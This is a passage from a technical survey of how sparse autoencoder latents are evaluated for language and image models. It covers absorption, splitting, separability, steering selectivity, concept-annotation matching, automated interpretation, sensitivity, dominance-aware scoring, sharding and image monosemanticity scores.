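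For each of the 26 letters, they trained a logistic regression probe on these activations. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the model, using SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and a range of L0 values. In each SAE, they selected the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. Selecting latents with a *k*-sparse probe with *k* = 1 gave nearly the same set.

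Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but the latents did not do as well as the probes in any SAE. As in SynthSAEBench, precision was high and recall low at low L0, and the reverse was true at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. In *Sparse but Wrong*, by contrast, *k*-sparse probes on the same model worked best at an L0 near 200. First letters may be unusual, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an ideal L0 from their averages because the best value differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

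To detect splitting, they increased the number of latents in a *k*-sparse probe up to 15 and counted a split whenever an added latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, which one SAE split into lowercase and capital, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later latent added less than 0.01. For N, the second latent also added less than 0.01. The threshold of 0.03 is a judgement call, but they report that anything between 0.01 and 0.05 works about as well. Splits were more common at low L0.

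### The missing "short"

In the earlier example of absorption, a general latent for S misses "short". This latent comes from an SAE for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, and its F1 is 0.81. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is in the activation.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the general latent adds on other words.

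Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They switched off latents one at a time and measured the margin between the model's output score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent lowered this margin by more than 6, and no other latent lowered it by as much as 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore depended on a small component of a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

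### How often absorption happens

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first use the *k*-sparse probe to find all the latents that share a letter. Setting these aside keeps harmless splits, such as capital and lowercase L, out of the count. They then collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. For each such word, they estimate the effect of switching off each of the other latents. The word counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 and that latent's cosine with the probe direction is above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

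The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Absorption appeared in every SAE the researchers tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other small language models. The rate also varied widely between letters, so a user can't infer how reliable one latent is from the average for its dictionary.

These rates are probably too low, because a word does not count if two latents share the absorbed direction or if the general latent still fires weakly. In a toy model where the strength of the general concept varied, its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the concept was present alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was present too. The activation fell to zero only when the general concept was weaker than usual. Absorption was milder but still present when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent's activation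 was then 0.67. Absorption in real models therefore doesn't need a perfect hierarchy, and much of it may be partial.

The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so changing a latent at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring what share of the probe direction each latent contributes, instead of switching latents off. This would work at every layer but would not show that the model uses the latent.

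In a further experiment they tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. This worked better with narrower dictionaries. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if the letter information for some words sits in other latents.

A newer comparison suggests that SAE design matters too. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in a tree where a child can fire only if its parent does. At an L0 of 80, their SAE matched or outperformed a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting.

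They also show why hierarchies are hard to study without labels. A common test treats one latent as the parent of another if the first fires nearly every time the second does. By that test, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", only because the time latent was weakly active on those party names. The test can also miss a real parent, because full absorption stops the parent from firing on the inputs where the child fires.

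### Separability and width

The first-letter study counts against wide dictionaries, but it mainly tests concept identifiability. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that wider dictionaries did better on monosemanticity. They compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B with latents from two Gemma Scope SAEs, using five data sets in which every word or text belongs to one of several classes, such as parts of speech or news topics.

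They first listed, for each class, the 80 units (neurons or latents) with the highest average activation, and measured how much the lists overlapped. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for neurons, about 18% for latents in the narrower SAE, and lower still for latents in the wider one. The other data sets showed the same order.

Their main measure also takes into account how strongly a unit fires. Let $f_{ij}$ be the distribution of unit $j$'s activation on inputs from class $i$, let $M_j$ be the average of these distributions over the $k$ classes, and let $H$ be entropy. The separability of the unit is

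$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(M_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_{ij})}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different several distributions are. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if no two classes ever produce the same activation. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a score of 1 to any unit active for only one class, and average the scores over all units in the layer.

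| Data set | Classes | Neurons | SAE, width 16K, L0 116 | SAE, width 65K, L0 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| DBpedia topics | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The gap between neurons and latents is large in every row except emotions. The gap between the two widths is smaller, and some of it may come from how rarely the latents fire. An average latent is active on about 0.7% of inputs in the narrower SAE and 0.14% in the wider one (L0 divided by width). A latent that fires on only one test input always scores 1. If a latent fires on three random news stories, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all three share a topic, which also gives a score of 1. An untrained SAE with the same width and L0 would show how much of the rise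 is due to rarity. The wider SAE also had a lower L0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

The score uses a looser definition of monosemanticity than most. A latent that always fired at 20 on sports stories and at 60 on business stories would score high, because its strength shows which topic is present. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic. That is reasonable for someone who reads the exact activation, but switching the latent off would affect both topics. A perfectly monosemantic latent can also score low if its concept is not one of the classes. For example, a latent that responded only to quotation marks would score close to 0 if they were equally common in all news topics and activated it equally strongly in each.

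### Erasing a concept

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether separable latents make it easier to remove one class from the model without harming the others. For each activation, their method calculates the probability that the target class produced it, assuming all classes are equally common, and reduces the activation in proportion to that probability. An activation typical only of the target class almost disappears, while one equally typical of every class shrinks only a little.

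The score was the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. On DBpedia, it was 0.11 for neurons, 0.31 for the narrower SAE and 0.40 for the wider one. On emotions, the narrower SAE did slightly better than the wider one, with 0.27 against 0.23, but on parts of speech it did no better than the neurons.

Switching off the most active latents entirely worked much worse. With that method, SAEs beat neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, against 38 of 40 with the probability-based method. Across neurons and SAEs from two language models, separability correlated at 0.77 with the average success of the partial methods. But the pooled data include the large gap between neurons and latents, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether a wider SAE is better than a narrower one.

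Erasure can also work well when concept identifiability is poor. The probability-based method adjusts every unit in the layer, so it can remove a concept that is spread over hundreds of latents.

### Voice, tense, sentiment and domain

Mueller and colleagues gave every sentence several labels, so both criteria can be tested on the same data. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with labels for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and domain (four). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They generated about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The grammar also let them choose how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated.

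The experiments used several kinds of SAE trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, along with public SAEs trained on ordinary text. Disentanglement was high but completeness was low, and most *k*-sparse probes levelled off at about ten latents. The public SAEs did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences, so the spread of concepts across latents is not just a result of the artificial training data.

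The figure of ten is consistent with the low completeness, because completeness counts every latent that the full classifier uses, including redundant ones, while the *k*-sparse probe shows how many are enough. The plain ReLU SAEs had not levelled off even at 50 latents, but between 40% and 50% of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with less than 3% in the TopK SAEs. Because they were hardly sparse, their result is little evidence of what a well-tuned ReLU SAE would do.

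The sentences may have encouraged splitting, because the grammar fills each slot from a list that usually has more than ten words. A latent for "brilliant" would fire only on positive sentences but miss every positive sentence that uses another word, which would produce high disentanglement and low completeness. High disentanglement is also easier to reach with four concepts than with forty, because a latent can mix any number of unlabelled concepts without lowering the score.

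For one SAE design, the best correlation between a latent and each concept stayed steady until the correlation between two concept values in the training data reached about 0.5. For sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, it stayed steady even when the concept values had a correlation of 1, as the theory behind them predicts. Supervised probes outperformed every SAE up to a correlation of 0.9, and Mueller and colleagues recommend them to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

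### Steering with one latent

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a latent that fires for only one concept also affects only that concept. They took the latent most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that any change came from the steering. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds that each concept value was present.

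A latent's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the total size of its effects on the values of other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. The table shows results for SAEs trained with a weak correlation of 0.1.

| SAE design | Pythia-70M: mean | Pythia-70M: best | Gemma-2-2B: mean | Gemma-2-2B: best |
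|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

In every case, the side effects combined were larger on average than the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was roughly 40% to 50% as large as the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.29, and about 15% as large at 0.84. Steering usually pushed the target in the right direction. For example, with the opening "Once upon a time", turning up a science latent in Gemma-2-2B produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder.

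When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore come from the individual latents rather than from interactions between them.

One possible reason is that the decoder directions mix concepts even though each latent activates for only one, as with a "dog" latent whose direction includes some "leash". Another is that later layers of the model link the concepts. A third is that five times the normal maximum is far outside the range the model usually encounters. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by correlation, made the effects larger but slightly less selective. In any case, high disentanglement is not enough to show that a latent has monosemantic effects.

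### Matching latents to birds and everyday scenes

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), evaluates SAEs on two sets of labelled images. CUB contains bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. All designs except JumpReLU used 32 active latents per image.

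The simplest way to match a concept to a latent is to choose the single latent with the highest F1, counting any activation above zero as firing. This method gives a latent no credit for encoding several things at different strengths, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues chose to give credit for that.

The second method builds a small coalition of latents, usually at most three. It first selects the latent that best matches all the images with the concept. It then removes the images this latent covers and selects the latent that best matches the rest. An image counts as detected if any latent in the coalition fires. The process stops early if another latent would not raise the coalition's F1.

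Selecting each latent by F1 can lead to a dead end, so Klotz and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for both dogs and bread, with 100 images of each, and three other latents that divide the dogs among them.

| Latent | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
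|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs and all bread | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 40 of the dogs | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Another 30 dogs | 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| The last 30 dogs | 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

With $F_1$, the procedure selects the mixed latent, which already matches every dog. The coalition's score then stays at 0.67, because adding latents can improve recall but cannot remove false positives. With $F_{0.5}$, the procedure selects the three clean latents one after another and reaches a perfect score.

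Coalitions scored higher than single latents for every SAE design, which is evidence that the SAEs split many concepts. When Klotz and colleagues allowed coalitions of up to 20 latents from one TopK SAE, the coalitions for half of the bird attributes had five or fewer latents, and very few had more than ten. The gain came from choosing latents that complement each other. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on the scenes, the coalition method had a corrected score of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1.

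The method can recover a concept that is split across several latents, but not one that the SAE represents as a combination of other concepts. In the paper's example, an SAE might represent "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A coalition of the two would fire on every striped bird and every visible belly, because it needs only one active member, whereas detecting striped bellies would require both latents to fire. The dictionary may therefore represent some low-scoring concepts well, as combinations of latents.

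As with the MCC, accidental matches inflate the scores of wide dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues confirmed that the scores of untrained SAEs rise steadily with width, so they subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a concept well while responding to something correlated with it. If nearly all the birds with spotted breasts in the data belong to two species, a latent for those species will match "spotted breast" well. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. They used an image generator to edit bird photographs, for example by changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and to remove one kind of object from the scenes. After checking the pairs, they had 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes.

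When an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, where a group counts as on if any of its latents fires. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the scene edits only remove objects. Untrained SAEs scored near zero.

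The edits are not perfect. People checked every pair of scenes in the final set, but only those pairs of birds that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check, they rejected about 11% of the unflagged pairs of birds.

Klotz and colleagues also counted how often an edit to one attribute changed the latents for other attributes, which should have stayed the same. This happened in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They consider these rates low, but the changes mean that either the edits altered more than intended or the latents are less selective than their matches suggest.

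### Why moderate widths came out best

The two tests often gave different answers about width. The table shows the trends for coalitions in SAEs trained on CLIP.

| Design | Birds: matching | Birds: edited pairs | Scenes: matching | Scenes: edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows matching | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large widths |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Rises, then levels off | Peaks at 2,048, then flat |
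| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large widths |
| JumpReLU | Rises to 4,096 after a dip | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

Matching on the scenes mostly levelled off between 512 and 1,024 latents, and scores on the edited pairs tended to fall after that. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate widths, here a few hundred to about a thousand latents.

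Latents in a wide dictionary may each pick out one species or one type of scene. They would match the labels that usually go with that species or scene, but would not react when an edit changed only the labelled attribute. This would explain why matching can improve while the response to edits gets worse. One sports ball latent, from a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, fits this explanation. The four images that activated it most were all about tennis, but not all showed a ball.

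The results for the birds may have a simpler explanation. Reconstruction error on test images rose as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs got wider, which suggests that they were overfitting a limited set of photographs. Their best width might be larger with more training data. Overfitting cannot explain the results for the scenes, where reconstruction kept improving with width.

The recommendation also depends on the image model. With DINOv2, wide dictionaries lost less on the edited pairs, and the Matryoshka SAE for birds kept improving up to the largest widths. The widest dictionary in these experiments has a quarter as many latents as the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE in the language studies, so the results do not show that 16,000 latents are too many for Gemma-2-2B. The experiments still show that better matching scores in a wider dictionary are not enough to establish that its latents track the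 labelled concepts.

### What labels can and cannot show

Labels are well suited to testing concept identifiability. A researcher who knows every word in the test set that starts with S can count each one that a latent misses against its recall. Probes also showed that the activations contain the information, detecting it more accurately than single latents did in the first-letter study, the generated sentences and the photographs.

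The evidence about monosemanticity is weaker, because a latent's precision depends on which other inputs are in the test set. A latent that fired on both words starting with S and legal citations would appear monosemantic in the first-letter study, because the study's prompts contain no legal citations.

The comparison leaves out most latents. With 80 kinds of object and at most three latents for each, the scenes can test no more than 240 latents, or about 6% of a dictionary of 4,096. For the birds, the limit is 936 latents, or 23%. First letters involve far less than 1% of the latents in a Gemma Scope SAE.

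The labels also contain errors and may draw distinctions that the latents do not. In one test, the latents matched to orange upperparts responded most to birds with orange plumage, but on three of the four top images the orange was on the underside. These latents seem to track the colour regardless of its location, which counts as an error in the score. Some birds with striped breasts lacked that label. For purple underparts, which are rare in the data, none of the four top images showed the attribute, probably because the SAE was trained on too few examples to learn a latent for it.

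Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched latents represent unlabelled backgrounds or low-level visual properties. Such latents could be perfectly monosemantic and useful to the model, but researchers can't check this with a list of bird parts or household objects.

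## Judging latents from the inputs that activate them

For most latents in a large dictionary, researchers have no matching label, so they judge the latents by reading the inputs that activate them. The Arabic-script latent in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) was an unusually easy case. Arabic characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a short program could score how likely any token was to be Arabic. "Towards Monosemanticity" used these scores to check the latent's precision and recall, which it called specificity and sensitivity.

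The latent's precision was 81% overall but only 25% where it was barely active. There was less evidence on recall. The latent missed the "al-" prefixes, and when the model reads a character as several tokens, it fired only on the last one, while another latent fired on the first. The only overall figure was a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and the program's score, over 40 million tokens. A correlation falls both when a latent fires in the wrong places and when it misses the right ones, so recall cannot be worked out from the correlation alone.

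For most latents nobody can write such a program, because no set of characters identifies sarcasm or a harmful request.

### Automated interpretation

Automated interpretation replaces the program with a language model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, outline the standard procedure, which dates from 2023 and originally served to explain neurons:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record where the latent fires.
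2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate the latent, and ask it to write a short explanation of what they have in common.
3. Give the explanation to another language model, the judge, along with new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's activations.
4. Score the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The score bears on monosemanticity because a latent that fires on several unrelated things is hard to explain in a sentence. How informative the score is depends on the test passages. Zhang and Wang suppose that their latent for Socrates and Los Angeles fires on about 0.01% of tokens. If the judge is tested on 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, there is a 90% chance that the latent fires on none of them. If the judge then always answers "does not fire", an explanation that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score, and so would a completely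 wrong one. Conversely, if a latent fires on nearly every token, the test may include no token on which it doesn't fire.

In some versions, the judge instead estimates the activation's strength on a ten-step scale up to the latent's maximum. One extreme activation can then push almost all the others into the lowest steps, where the differences between them are lost.

Choosing half the test passages from those that activate the latent solves the problem of rare latents, but it doesn't test recall. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 passages contains a harmful request, and that a latent fires on a tenth of these and on nothing else. The explainer receives only harmful requests and outputs "harmful requests". The judge gets 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that do not. On average, only about 0.05 of the random passages will contain a harmful request that the latent missed. The explanation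 will nearly always get a perfect score, even though the latent's recall is 10%.

### Testing what a latent misses

Finding a latent's misses requires inputs on which it should activate. Earlier methods used the latent's explanation to get them, either by asking a language model to write passages that fit the explanation or by searching existing text for such passages. If the latent doesn't activate on these passages, either it misses some instances of its concept or the explanation is broader than what the latent represents.

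Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. For each latent, they collected the ten passages with the strongest activations from 2 million tokens of text, plus five drawn at random with stronger activations more likely. Each passage included the token on which the latent fired and the ten tokens on either side. They gave these passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for new passages that kept what the examples had in common and varied only where the examples varied. A latent's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages on which it fires. In early trials they also put an automated explanation in the prompt, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many explanations were too general.

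A low score counts against the latent only if the new passages resemble the old ones. Tian and colleagues therefore showed human judges several passages that activate a latent, plus one more passage whose source they did not reveal.

| Source of the extra passage | Number | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this latent but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, one "unrelated" |
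| Real text that activated this latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The passages that failed to activate their latents looked almost as relevant as real activating text, so most of the failures seem to come from the latents. This check included only latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Tian and colleagues also looked for copying, which would make sensitivity look too high. A generated passage shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating passage 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two activating passages.

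### Readable latents with gaps

Tian and colleagues first applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretation score and almost none with how often a latent fires.

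Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. "Many" somewhat overstates 6%, but users can't tell from the explanations which latents these are.

Individual scores are also noisy, because each is based on ten passages. If the passages are independent, a latent that would fire on 70% of all such text has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Some of the 82 would therefore probably score higher on a larger sample. The same latent would score 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time, so chance can't explain much of the lowest group. A flaw in the test might explain a few cases. Eight of the interpretable latents never fired on the new passages, and Tian and colleagues suspect that, for three of them, the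 passages began with the triggering words, without the context that normally comes before them.

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the latents were reweighted so that every SAE had the same mix of rare and common ones. Wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in a second collection from the public benchmark SAEBench, which covers seven SAE designs with widths from 4,096 to 65,536. The trend held even for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of wide dictionaries.

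These averages leave out many latents. To be included, a latent had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and still fire on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues cut them to short passages. The second condition excluded 51% of the remaining latents at the smallest Gemma Scope width and 79% at the largest. The averages therefore favour latents that are common and need little context. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with other cut-offs. If the excluded latents are harder to trigger than the rest, the real decline may be steeper, but the method cannot test them.

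### Sensitivity is not quite recall

Sensitivity compares a latent with the concept its own examples suggest, whereas recall compares it with a concept chosen in advance. If a fifth of dogs are poodles, a latent that fires on every poodle and no other dog has a recall of 20% for "dog". But its examples all show poodles, so the new inputs would too, and its sensitivity would be 100%. A dictionary could therefore split every concept into narrower concepts without lowering sensitivity.

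The test is better suited to gaps that don't follow a recognisable boundary. Absorption can produce such gaps, but whether the test detects them depends on their size. The latent for words starting with S that misses "short" would lose sensitivity only if one of the ten new passages used "short" as its S word. If specific latents had absorbed a third of all S words, weighted by how often the language model writes them, sensitivity would fall to about 0.67.

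The decline with width therefore suggests that the latents of wide dictionaries are less reliable even for the narrower concepts they appear to represent. It does not measure how much these dictionaries split concepts.

### The latents that matter most

Average sensitivity gives every latent equal weight, but Zhang and Wang reject equal weighting when scoring a whole dictionary. Their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ranks latents by dominance, their share of the total activation, and scores each quarter of the ranking separately.

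DAME keeps the explanation step of automated interpretation but changes the test. It sorts inputs into low, medium and high groups according to the latent's own range of activations. In each question, the judge sees one input from each group and uses only the explanation to rank the three by activation. The latent's score is the share of questions ranked perfectly, so random guessing would give about 17%. Because every question includes a strong activation, a rare latent no longer passes just by never firing during the test.

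To test whether the ranking helps, Zhang and Wang took 80 synthetic latents and wrote a wrong explanation for each that swapped the high and medium inputs. DAME scored the correct explanation better in all 80 cases, and the ten-step scale did so in 67. Yes-or-no prediction did so in at most 22, because swapping high and medium doesn't change whether the latent fires.

They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, with over 28,000 sampled latents. On average, the judge ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap varied between designs:

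| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |

The overall difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. But it is fairly robust, since it persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations, compared only latents that fire about equally often, and changed the language models that wrote and judged the explanations. The differences between designs are less certain. Zhang and Wang suspect that JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were exceptions because their settings produced a high L0. When they controlled sparsity directly on synthetic data, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

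A low ranking score might also mean that a latent represents one thing that is hard to describe. To rule this out, Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts and measured how consistently each latent fired only where a single concept occurred. The most dominant quarter again did worse. This test needs no language model and, like precision, does not penalize a latent for covering only part of its concept. It is therefore better evidence of polysemanticity than the ranking scores.

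The result matters most to people who trace a model's answer to the latents that contributed most to it, because those latents are likely to be dominant.

### Sharding

Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average active latent.

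These near-duplicates often fire on different inputs, and the training objective helps explain why. If two latents had the same encoder row, they would always fire together, and a single latent that added the sum of their decoder directions could replace both, giving the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. The sparsity penalty therefore discourages duplicates that fire together, but not those that fire on different inputs.

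Zhang and Wang define sharding as two latents having nearly the same decoder direction but different encoder rows, and firing on complementary inputs. In a hypothetical example, several latents all write "colour" into the reconstruction, but each fires only when colour appears in a particular context. Someone who traced a model's answers would find a different colour latent for each context and might never notice that colour was the common factor.

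Their real example is a pair of latents from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessive forms such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The cosine is 0.21 between their encoder rows and 0.74 between their decoder directions. In the test text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

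To test whether the two latents also affect the model in the same way, Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was naturally active. They scaled the two directions to the same length and measured the change in the model's output score for one chosen next token, "aim". Both directions raised the score by similar amounts on average, 0.56 and 0.61. The first raised it in 15 of 18 prompts and the second in 16. Their effects were also much more alike than those of control pairs with less similar decoder directions.

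The test shows that the two latents can have the same effect on the rest of the model, at least for this token. This is unsurprising, given how similar their directions are. Whether they split one concept again depends on the list of concepts. If the list contains "determiner", the two latents split it, but if it contains "definite article" and "possessive", each concept has its own latent.

One pair is also weak evidence of how common sharding is. In a broader analysis of latents with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly in a subset of the places where the other did, which is how a general and a specific latent might look without full absorption. Someone reading one latent at a time would see neither pattern, because each latent's inputs can look coherent on their own, as the inputs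 for "the" and for possessives do.

### Similar images

With images, a score can do without explanations altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. A separate image model, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is $\tilde{a}_n$. The score is then an average over all pairs of images, in which pairs that both activate the latent strongly count most:

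$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Suppose a latent activates with strength 1 on each of two photographs of dogs and 0.5 on a photograph of bread. If the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the two dog photographs and 0.1 between each of them and the bread photograph, the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. Without the bread photograph, the score would be 0.8.

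To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The participants saw only the top images, so the study doesn't show whether people would also agree about weaker activations.

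Latents scored far higher than the original neurons of the image model CLIP, which all scored about 0.01. The rescaling accounts for part of this gap. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so those images have no weight. A neuron typically takes positive and negative values across all images, so nearly every image has a substantial weight after rescaling. The neuron's score is therefore close to the average similarity of random images, regardless of what it responds to most. This would explain why the neurons' scores were almost identical.

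Comparisons between SAEs are safer, and they show a mixed effect of width. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives these scores for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, with width expressed as a multiple of the layer's 768 dimensions.

| Width | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
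| ×4 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| ×16 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| ×64 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The paper emphasises the highest score, which tends to increase with dictionary width, but the average score peaks when the dictionary is four times the layer's size and then falls below its starting point. The widest dictionary still has more high-scoring latents in total because it has so many latents.

Latents that rarely fire would explain why the highest scores rise and the lowest scores fall. If a latent fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, which is 1 for near-duplicate photographs and around zero for unrelated ones. At the largest width, the highest score was exactly 1.00 for every layer and both designs tested, and a latent that fired on a varied set of images seems unlikely to reach that score.

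Stricter sparsity had a clearer effect. As the number of active latents per image fell from 50 to 1, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.37, but the share of variance that the SAE explained dropped from 75% to 31%.

### Similar sets of active latents

The MonoSemanticity score depends heavily on which image model measures the similarity. CLIP's original neurons average about 0.01 when DINOv2 is used, but 0.48 when a version of CLIP is used. CLIP gives similar vectors to almost all images, so any set of images looks more coherent. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports an average cosine between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for the image model BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. When the researchers scored the same SAEs with each of the three, the scores were highest with CLIP, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3.

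They propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which compares images by the SAE's own latents and so needs no outside model and no labels. A latent counts as active on an image if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. For two images with sets of active latents $B_n$ and $B_m$, the similarity is the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one:

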